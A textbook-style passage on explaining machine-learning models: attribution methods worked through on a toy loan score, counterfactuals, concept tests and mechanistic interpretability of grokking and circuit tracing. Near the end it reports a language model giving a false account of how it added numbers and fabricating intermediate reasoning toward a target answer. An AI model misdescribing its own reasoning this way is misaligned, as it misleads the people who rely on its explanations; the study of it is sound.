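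### Whether tested reliability is enough

Several philosophers think that the demand for explanations is a mistake, at least where a model has done well in tests. Alex John London made the case for medicine in 2019, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A doctor is justified in using a tool if there is good evidence that it does its job well.
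2. Careful testing can supply that evidence without anyone knowing how the tool works.
3. Medicine already accepts this for treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still don't know for certain why lithium steadies mood.
4. Insisting on explanations can mean choosing a less accurate model, and patients then pay for the errors.
5. So doctors should not make explanation a condition of using a model that careful tests have shown to be accurate.

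London also distrusts medical explanations because plausible ones have often been wrong. Doctors used to give certain drugs to heart-attack survivors on the theory that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but a large trial found more deaths among the patients who took them.

Durán's computational reliabilism, the view that a reliable process is enough to justify belief, gives the second premise a more general basis. He developed it with Nico Formanek for computer simulations. Evidence of reliability can come from checks on the code, comparisons with known results, tests of whether different models agree, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgement, none of which requires anyone to follow the computation itself.

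In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan criticizes the demand for interpretable algorithms. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technique has provided it. She also argues that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, which they can often reach in other ways. For example, one can find out whether a bank discriminates by examining its training data and comparing its decisions for different groups.

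The second premise is weaker for networks than for drugs, because a track record may not carry over to new conditions. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital, though patients respond to it differently, whereas a network's accuracy can also change with the make of the scanner and how technicians use it. London can reply that this calls for more testing, and he does want developers to validate a system for its particular task. But a hospital can't test every condition in advance. If a faithful explanation showed that the network was relying on the technicians' label, the hospital would know where to test next.

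Testing is harder still for the loan. If the bank approves 7,000 of 10,000 applicants, it learns which of those 7,000 repay, but not whether the other 3,000 would have. It therefore can't tell directly from its records how often its refusals were mistaken. It could find out by lending to some of the people its model rejects, but that costs money. Without such an experiment, the bank has the least evidence of reliability for its refusals, which are the decisions people want to contest.

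The first premise also concerns only whether someone may rely on an output, and the applicant has other needs. Even if the bank knew that 95% of its refusals were correct, five of every hundred people it refused would have a legitimate complaint, and they could not use that figure to show that they were among the five. Durán concedes something similar for medicine, writing with Karin Jongsma that a reliable result justifies a doctor's belief but does not by itself settle what the doctor should do.

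Krishnan is right that the word is vague, but the separate uses of explanations are specific. Researchers have begun to measure, for example, whether radiologists reject more of a network's wrong answers when they see an explanation. Her argument is more useful when applied to each use in turn, to ask whether some other method would do the job better. Comparing decisions across groups is probably a better way to detect discrimination by a bank than reading explanations one at a time, but an applicant can't learn from that comparison that the bank has confused her debts with someone else's.

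The case for reliability is therefore strong for the scan, because the patient mostly needs a correct diagnosis and doctors can later check the network's answer against the biopsy. It would be hard to justify a hospital's decision to reject a thoroughly tested network only because nobody could explain it. But if the bank answered the applicant's complaint with accuracy figures, it would not be addressing her complaint, and it would also be violating the GDPR if its model alone had refused her.

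## Explaining one prediction by attributions and counterfactuals

Most methods used to explain a single output of a trained model date from 2013 to 2017, and all are post hoc. Five of the six best-known methods produce attributions, which give each input feature a number for its share in the prediction. The sixth produces counterfactual explanations. These methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and a loan score with two inputs can show why.

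### A score small enough to check by hand

Suppose a bank computes

f = 10a + 20ab

and lends to anyone who scores at least 15. The input a is 1 if the applicant has a regular income and 0 if she doesn't. The input b is 1 if somebody has agreed to guarantee the loan, and otherwise 0. An income is worth 10 points. A guarantor is worth 20, but only to an applicant with an income, because the second term is zero whenever a is zero. Applicants with neither score 0, and so do those with only a guarantor. An income alone gives 10 points and both together give 30, so only people with both get the loan.

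A model this simple doesn't need an explanation method, but it is useful for checking what the methods do. Take an applicant who has both the income and the guarantor and scores 30. Ten of her points clearly come from her income. The other 20 come from the income and the guarantor together, and the formula doesn't determine how to divide them. Attribution methods are, in effect, different rules for dividing them.

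### Gradients and saliency maps

The earliest of the six methods comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They began with a case in which the answer is easy. If the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any particular image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

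S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

Here S is the network's score for the class, b is a constant, and w is the gradient, a list with one slope for each pixel. Each slope is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation can compute all of them in a single backward pass. A saliency map displays the size of each slope and ignores its sign. In a colour photograph, where every pixel has three values, the map uses the largest of the three slopes.

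The map therefore shows which pixels would alter the score most if they changed a little. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, and they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest. Their error rate of 46.4% was respectable for a network trained only on labels, without boxes, though the winner's was 29.9%. They also noted that a map may pick out only the most distinctive part of an object.

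If we treat a and b as able to take values between 0 and 1, the loan score's slope is 10 + 20b with respect to a and 20a with respect to b. For the applicant with both, the slopes are 30 and 20. People often turn slopes into shares by multiplying each one by the value of its input. Both inputs are 1 here, so the shares are also 30 and 20. They add up to 50, although the score is only 30. The method counts the 20 joint points twice because each slope is calculated with the other input already present.

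A gradient can also miss a feature altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU, a common component of deep networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then it levels off. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a saliency map would show x as irrelevant. But x is the only input, and the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0. The function σ in Nielsen's digit reader flattens out in the same way near 0 and 1, so slopes can be smallest just when a network is most confident.

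### Grad-CAM

Another weakness of maps made from pixel gradients is that they look nearly the same whichever class they are meant to explain, according to *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" may mark both animals.

Grad-CAM works with a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. Image networks consist largely of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across their input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly its pattern appears at each place. Late in the network these patterns can be as complex as parts of objects, and the grids still preserve rough positions. The method first computes the slope of the class score y with respect to every cell of a feature map Aᵏ and averages the slopes over the map's Z cells:

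αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

The number αₖ measures how much that pattern favours the class. The method then adds up the feature maps with these numbers as weights and discards whatever is negative:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in one widely used network, which software stretches over the photograph as a blurred heatmap. The heatmap shows which regions contain evidence for the class. In the photograph of the two animals, the heatmap for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the one for "boxer" covers the dog.

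Selvaraju and colleagues also altered that photograph, in a way people could not see, until the network assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to its showing an airliner. The heatmaps for the cat and the dog still covered the right animals. They reasonably present this as a sign of robustness, but it also shows how limited a heatmap is as an explanation. A user can request a map for any class, even one to which the network assigns almost no probability, and may get a sensible-looking result. The map shows where the evidence for a cat is, but not why the network classified the image as an airliner rather than a cat.

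Heatmaps can still reveal faults. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and it classified only 82% of test images correctly. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then checked the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures the same, and the retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set.

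### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with the problem of levelled-off functions by measuring slopes along a whole path instead of at one point. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of the features, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x. The attribution for feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

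where F is the model and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice a program computes the slope at 20 to 300 evenly spaced points, takes the average, and multiplies it by the distance the feature has moved. For the function that levels off, the path from 0 to 2 has a slope of 1 in its first half and 0 in its second. The average is ½, and ½ × 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

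Integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. In the loan example, let the baseline be an applicant with neither income nor guarantor. As a and b rise together from 0 to 1, the slope for a climbs from 10 to 30 and averages 20, while the slope for b climbs from 0 to 20 and averages 10. The income therefore gets 20 and the guarantor 10, which adds up to 30 and splits the joint points evenly.

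Suppose the baseline is instead someone with a guarantor but no income, who also scores 0. The applicant has a guarantor too, so b doesn't change and gets no points, and income gets all 30. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares the applicant with a person who has neither advantage, and the second compares her with a person who lacks only the income. Miller found that "why" questions in ordinary conversation usually contain a comparison, and in an attribution the comparison is with the baseline. If a bank reports attributions without naming the baseline, readers can't tell which comparison they explain.

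For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an entirely black image as the baseline, since it contains no objects and the network's scores for it are close to zero. But the formula then gives any black pixel in the photograph an attribution of zero, however much the network depends on it, because the pixel is the same as in the baseline. If a dark spot on a scan indicates a disease, the darkest part of the spot will not show up in the attributions.

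Sundararajan, Taly and Yan justified their method, integrated gradients, by listing conditions that any attribution should satisfy. One is that two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions, even if they compute that output differently. Another is that two input features with interchangeable roles and equal values should get equal attributions. They argued from these conditions because they could not find an experiment that would distinguish a fault in the method from a fault in the model.

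The method did help them find a fault in a model that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a given protein. Several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours, which made no chemical sense. The cause was the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

### LIME's local approximation

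Gradient methods need access to the inside of the network. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, only needs to run the model, so it works for a model of any kind. It has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
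2. Make many variants of the input by removing parts at random. In a photograph, this means turning patches grey.
3. Run the model on every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight that is larger the more closely it resembles the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few parts to the model's outputs, and show its coefficients to the user.

As a formula, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

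Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

Here f(z) is the real model's output for a variant, and g(z′) is the simple model's output given only which parts are present. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the variant's distance from the original. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complicated explanations, for instance by excluding any that use more than ten patches.

For the loan applicant with both advantages, the only four variants score 30, 10, 0 and 0. No weighted sum fits them all. If the four count equally, the best fit is −5 + 20a + 10b, which gives the applicant 25 points instead of 30. If removing an input halves a variant's weight each time, the best fit is about −8.9 + 23.3a + 13.3b, which gives her 27.8. As the closest variants get more weight, the coefficients approach 30 and 20, the slopes at the applicant's own position. So LIME's answer depends on σ, which sets the size of the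 neighbourhood and has no correct value.

The choice of parts also limits what can be explained. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no list of patches can explain the label. They also acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful weighted sum, and suggest telling the user how well the approximation fits.

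### The husky-and-wolf test

The best-known demonstration of LIME uses a deliberately flawed classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. Because the researchers knew which shortcut the classifier used, they could test whether other people would discover it.

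The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Each student first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again.

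| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

LIME's explanations pointed to a real fault, and most of the students understood what they saw. That is good evidence that LIME can help trained people find an obvious shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that their sample was small, and the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Twelve students had already thought of the snow, and others might have done so on a second look.

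A bigger limitation is that the students judged only one classifier, a bad one. A display that made people distrust every classifier would also have reduced the number who trusted this one. To find out whether explanations make reliance more appropriate, researchers must also test whether people shown explanations continue to trust a good classifier. Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues comes closer to this. Crowd workers saw explanations from two classifiers that labelled texts as Christian or atheist. The classifier with the higher test score (94.0% against 88.6%) did worse on new web pages because it relied on quirks of the original texts. Most workers correctly chose the other classifier.

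Snow is also an easy shortcut to show, because it fills separate patches of the picture and everyone recognises it. The result provides little evidence about subtler shortcuts, or about how often LIME's explanations are faithful to other models.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. Several researchers had already applied it to predictions when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, presented SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The rule adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each feature the average of the changes it makes when it is added:

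φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)].

The sum covers every set S of features that doesn't include i. The number of features is n, and f(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

The two features can be added in two orders, starting from the applicant with neither advantage. If the income comes first, it adds 10 and the guarantor then adds 20. If the guarantor comes first, it adds nothing and the income then adds 30. The averages are 20 for the income and 10 for the guarantor, the same as with integrated gradients.

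Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME, SHAP and several other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus a number for each feature that is present. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy all three of the following conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's output. A missing feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number must not fall. In the loan example, the equal-weight version of LIME violates the first condition because it adds up to 25 instead of 30. Lundberg and Lee fixed this by changing LIME's weights so that the fit must be exact when all the features are present and when none are. With these weights, LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values, and the best fit in the loan example is 20a + 10b.

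Methods other than SHAP can also be reasonable, despite the proof. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of its two inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attribute the whole rise to x₁, because it is the smaller input all along the straight path from the baseline to (1, 3). Shapley values give each input ½, because the output stays at 0 unless both inputs change. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

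SHAP also has to define a "missing" input, since most models can't run with blanks. Lundberg and Lee use averages, so the starting point is the model's average output over all cases. If the four kinds of loan applicant are equally common, the average score is 10. Learning that an applicant has an income raises the expected score to 20, and learning that she also has a guarantor raises it to 30. If the guarantor is learned first, the expected score rises to 15 and then to 30. Averaging over the two orders gives her income 12.5 points and her guarantor 7.5, which add up to the 20 points by which her score exceeds the average.

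Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as features are added. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so programs use a sample of them. Programs also often fill in missing features as if they were independent of the known ones, which can produce unrealistic combinations, such as a retired applicant aged 22. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that running a model on inputs unlike any in its training data could distort the attributions.

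Lundberg and Lee also tested SHAP against people's intuitions. They described a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither, and asked 30 people to divide the 2 points between the symptoms. SHAP matched their answers much more closely than rival methods did. Relative to a healthy patient's score of 0, Shapley values give each symptom 1 point. This is a natural way to share credit, but a reader may take "+1 for the cough" to mean that the score would be lower without the cough, when it would actually rise from 2 to 5.

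### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted explanations to help a person act on a decision or contest it, even if she learned nothing about how the model works. In their standard example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells her that she would have got it if she earned £45,000.

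Finding such a statement resembles training with the roles exchanged. The search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the example x until it becomes a nearby example x′ with the desired output y′:

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is large when the output is far from its target y′, and the second measures how far x′ is from the real person. The program solves for x′ repeatedly, with a larger λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′. Different random starting points can lead to different counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues consider this useful, because an applicant who can't raise her income may be able to change something else.

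Their results depended heavily on the distance d. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance-exam score and their race, and asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. When d was the sum of squared differences, the program proposed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. The distance treated one grade point as equal to one exam point, although exam scores vary far more. Wachter and colleagues recommend

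d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median distance of feature k from its own median, a measure of how much that feature usually varies. With this distance the program left the student's grade average alone and proposed an exam score of 34.9. Adding up absolute differences also tends to put the whole change into a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

For the two Black students among their five examples, the counterfactual changed the student's race to white as well as raising the exam score, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students left race unchanged, although they came from the same network. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

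The search also treats features as independent, so it ignores that an applicant who changes jobs to earn more may lose credit for long service. Wachter and colleagues accept this simplification partly because people also use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their records, and correcting one wrong entry doesn't change the others. Counterfactuals are harder to use with photographs. The nearest image that changes a network's answer may explain nothing to a person because it differs from the original by less than the eye can see, as with the cat and dog that a network classified as an airliner.

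### What the refused applicant needs to know

An applicant who has an income but no guarantor scores 10, and the bank refuses her. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both attribute 10 points to her income and 0 to her lack of a guarantor when the baseline is an applicant with neither. A counterfactual search finds that adding a guarantor would raise her score to 30 and get her the loan.

The attribution correctly explains the 10 points she has, none of which come from a guarantor, since she has none. But she needs another 5 points, and the attribution doesn't show how to get them. b stays at 0 from the baseline to her case, so the calculation never runs the model on anyone with a guarantor. A second bank might use the score f = 10a, which ignores guarantors. Her attributions there would also be 10 and 0, but adding a guarantor would not raise her score.

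Other baselines give other answers, as the table shows for both applicants.

| Method and baseline | Approved: income | Approved: guarantor | Refused: income | Refused: guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley, from neither | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley, from guarantor only | 30 | 0 | 20 | −10 |
| Shapley, from the average applicant | 12.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | −7.5 |
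| Integrated gradients or Shapley, from both | 0 | 0 | 0 | −20 |

The last row is the most useful to the refused applicant, because it compares her with somebody who got the loan. But she still has to know that the limit is 15 to work out whether 20 more points are enough. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) makes the general point that a feature can have a large share in a score and no effect on the decision. If the bank lowered its limit to 5, the approved applicant's guarantor would still get 10 points when measured from the applicant with neither advantage, but the approved applicant would get the loan even without a guarantor.

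*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much broader result. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear means that if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. For classes of models as rich as neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model would behave, including what a change to the input would do, whether the model uses a spurious feature, and how a person could get a different decision. Users therefore can't rely on these methods for such purposes without knowing more about the model, though the theorem doesn't show that attributions always mislead.

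Bilodeau and colleagues recommend specifying the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the refused applicant, the bank only has to set b to 1 and recompute the score. Attributions are better suited to explaining a difference that has already occurred, such as why this year's score is lower than last year's, if last year's data are the baseline. A radiologist can use a heatmap to decide where to look first, and an engineer can use LIME to list suspicious features to test.

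### Which methods people still use

SHAP and LIME were still among the most popular methods in 2025 and 2026, especially for tabular data such as credit records. Grad-CAM and its many variants remained common for images, and veterinary researchers were still comparing them on animal X-rays in 2025. Integrated gradients was also still used for deep networks. Plain saliency maps are now used mostly as baselines and as parts of other methods. The EU court's ruling of February 2025 gave counterfactuals some legal standing.

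None of these methods is well suited to language models that write long answers. Such a model makes a separate prediction for every word or piece of a word, so a 500-word answer would need at least 500 sets of attributions, each covering all the text before it.

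## Explaining a network by what goes on inside it

Attribution methods relate a network's output to its input but reveal little about the steps in between. Anyone who has the weights can inspect those steps. Researchers can record the value that any unit outputs (its activation), change it, and run the rest of the network to see the effect. Some use this access to test for a single concept chosen in advance, and others try to work out the network's whole algorithm.

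### Testing for a concept

People describe a zebra by its stripes rather than its pixels. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to test whether a network is sensitive to stripes when it recognises zebras, even if it was trained without a label for stripes.

The user collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, runs them all through the network, and records the activations of one layer. Each photograph becomes a point in a space with one dimension for each unit in that layer. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the points for striped things from the points for random photographs. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side.

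The effect of stripes on the zebra score for a photograph x is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where f(x) is the layer's activations and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into a zebra score. Suppose the layer has two units and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the zebra score rises by 2 for each unit of the first activation and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, S is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. A small push towards stripes would therefore raise the score. The method, called TCAV, reports the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

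Even a random set of photographs produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs for comparison, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. They discarded a result that made dots look important for zebras. In the results they kept, stripes mattered for classifying zebras and red for fire engines. The concept "female" mattered for aprons, even though the network had no label for gender.

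In another experiment, they trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see whether each one relied on the picture or the words, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty crowd workers who tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

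TCAV also helped with a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network's "mild" grade was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up, and the network did often grade mild cases too high. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like the network to give the aneurysms less weight. She could object because she already knew what the aneurysms indicate, which the TCAV score doesn't show because it describes only the network.

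A concept vector captures whatever the example photographs have in common, which may not be what the user meant. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first. The score also depends only on the sign of S, so a concept that raises every zebra score slightly gets the same 1.0 as one that raises them all a lot. Users can also test only the concepts they think of, so a hospital would learn about the technicians' label on its scans only if somebody tested for labels.

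### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the features and algorithms a network uses internally, including ones nobody expected. The field's clearest success is the analysis in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) of a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. This transformer has one layer and 512 hidden units, and it adds numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

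Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

The network had learned to add numbers as angles. On a clock, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because the hand's movements add up and full turns make no difference. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the network as doing this kind of clock addition on several circles at once. The algorithm has four steps:

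1. Turn each input into a point on a circle. The number a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. Combine the two points with the school formulas for adding angles: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct and smaller otherwise.
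4. Do this on five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and add up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

With only one circle, a wrong answer could score almost as high as the correct one. On the circle with k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. But on the circle with k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer gets 5 points and this one gets about 1.4.

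These formulas account for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores, but formulas can fit well even when a different algorithm produced the outputs. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) considers a rival algorithm, called "pizza", which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On artificial outputs built to follow the pizza algorithm, the formulas for the clock algorithm still explained 81% of the variance.

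Nanda and colleagues had better evidence from the weights, where they could see the network assembling the formulas, and from interventions, in which they altered parts of the network and measured the loss. The loss is a penalty for putting too little probability on the correct answer, and random guessing gives a loss of about 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
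| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple trigonometric formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

The network worked slightly better with only the parts that the explanation mentions, and without them it did worse than guessing. If those parts had been only a by-product of the real computation, removing them should have done much less damage.

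The explanation also showed why the network succeeded so late. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies through training and found that the network built its trigonometric algorithm gradually, between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while its performance on new pairs hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering. They had no general way to predict when such a jump will happen.

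This was an unusually easy case. Modular addition has a complete mathematical definition, so the researchers knew exactly what the network had to compute, and they could check every possible input. A single mechanism produced all of the network's answers, and centuries-old trigonometry is enough to describe it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reproduced the result but notes that its Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves, are specific to this task. Even in this easy case, the analysis took a great deal of manual work.

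### Units with several meanings

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a post by the AI company Anthropic, says that the developers of language models don't understand how the models do most of what they do. One obstacle is that a single unit in a model usually responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has units, so concepts have to share units.

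Two units could represent three concepts if "Texas" activates only the first, "poetry" only the second, and "arithmetic" both. The first unit would then respond to both Texas and arithmetic, so someone watching it alone would struggle to name it. The two activations together identify the concept if only one is present, but a text about Texan poetry would activate both units and look like arithmetic. If such combinations are rare, the model loses little by sharing units between concepts.

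A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo the sharing. It takes a layer's activations x, turns them into a much longer list of features f, and reconstructs x from the list:

f = ReLU(Ax + b), x̂ = Df + c.

Training adjusts A, b, D and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, and the second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each input from only a few features. When both units in the example are active, one "arithmetic" feature reconstructs them at a lower penalty than "Texas" and "poetry" together. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers fixed that feature at a high value, the model mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

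The labels are still people's guesses. The reconstruction is never perfect, and what it leaves out may matter. Researchers also choose how long the list is, and one feature in a short list may split into several in a longer one, so we can't treat the features as a fixed inventory of the model's concepts.

### Tracing an answer through a language model

Listing a network's features doesn't explain how they produce an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model, which substitutes a more readable component, called a cross-layer transcoder, for the original model's hidden units. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the hidden units' output instead of its own input. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model,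 using 30 million features.

For a given prompt, a program calculates how strongly each active feature influences the others and the output. It draws the result as an attribution graph and drops the weak connections. Researchers then group related features by hand. Where the replacement model's activations differ from the original's, the graph includes an error term that nobody can interpret.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph indicated that it didn't just recall a similar sentence it had memorised. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which confirmed that the model used this two-step route. The graph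 also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so this wasn't the only route.

The researchers also tried the method on medical questions. When the prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt didn't name the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, a symptom that fits a gallbladder problem. In a case of suspected heart trouble, however, they couldn't tell from the graph whether the model was comparing the two likely diagnoses.

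Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew their published examples from that quarter, and they say even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also don't explain how the model moves information from one word to another, because the replacement model copies those patterns from the original. The interventions provide good evidence that particular mechanisms exist, but not that the same mechanisms operate in other prompts.

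### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly, and the attribution graph shows it using two routes in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and leads to answers ending in 5. The two results together give 95.

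The last-digit feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

They then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph contains no sign of it. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model had produced the 95 it gave just before this question, and found the same parallel routes.

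Their explanation is that the model acquired the two abilities separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts. It learned to add as training adjusted its weights, and nothing in that process required it to use the textbook method. The reply therefore doesn't explain how the model arrived at 95, but it still has some value as a justification. Anyone can use it to check that 95 is right, much as a colleague can check the border of the mole that a dermatologist points to.

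If a bank had a language model assess a loan application and then explain its assessment, the letter to the applicant could sound sensible but misdescribe how the model reached its result. The EU's highest court requires the bank to describe the procedure it actually applied, and the model's explanation would be poor evidence of that procedure.

### Whether written reasoning explains an answer

The model described its addition only after it had answered. Reasoning models write out their working first, and since each new word depends on the text before it, the working can influence the answer. But the working may leave out other things that influence the answer. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, the model started from a target answer and worked backwards, making up an intermediate result that would lead to that answer.

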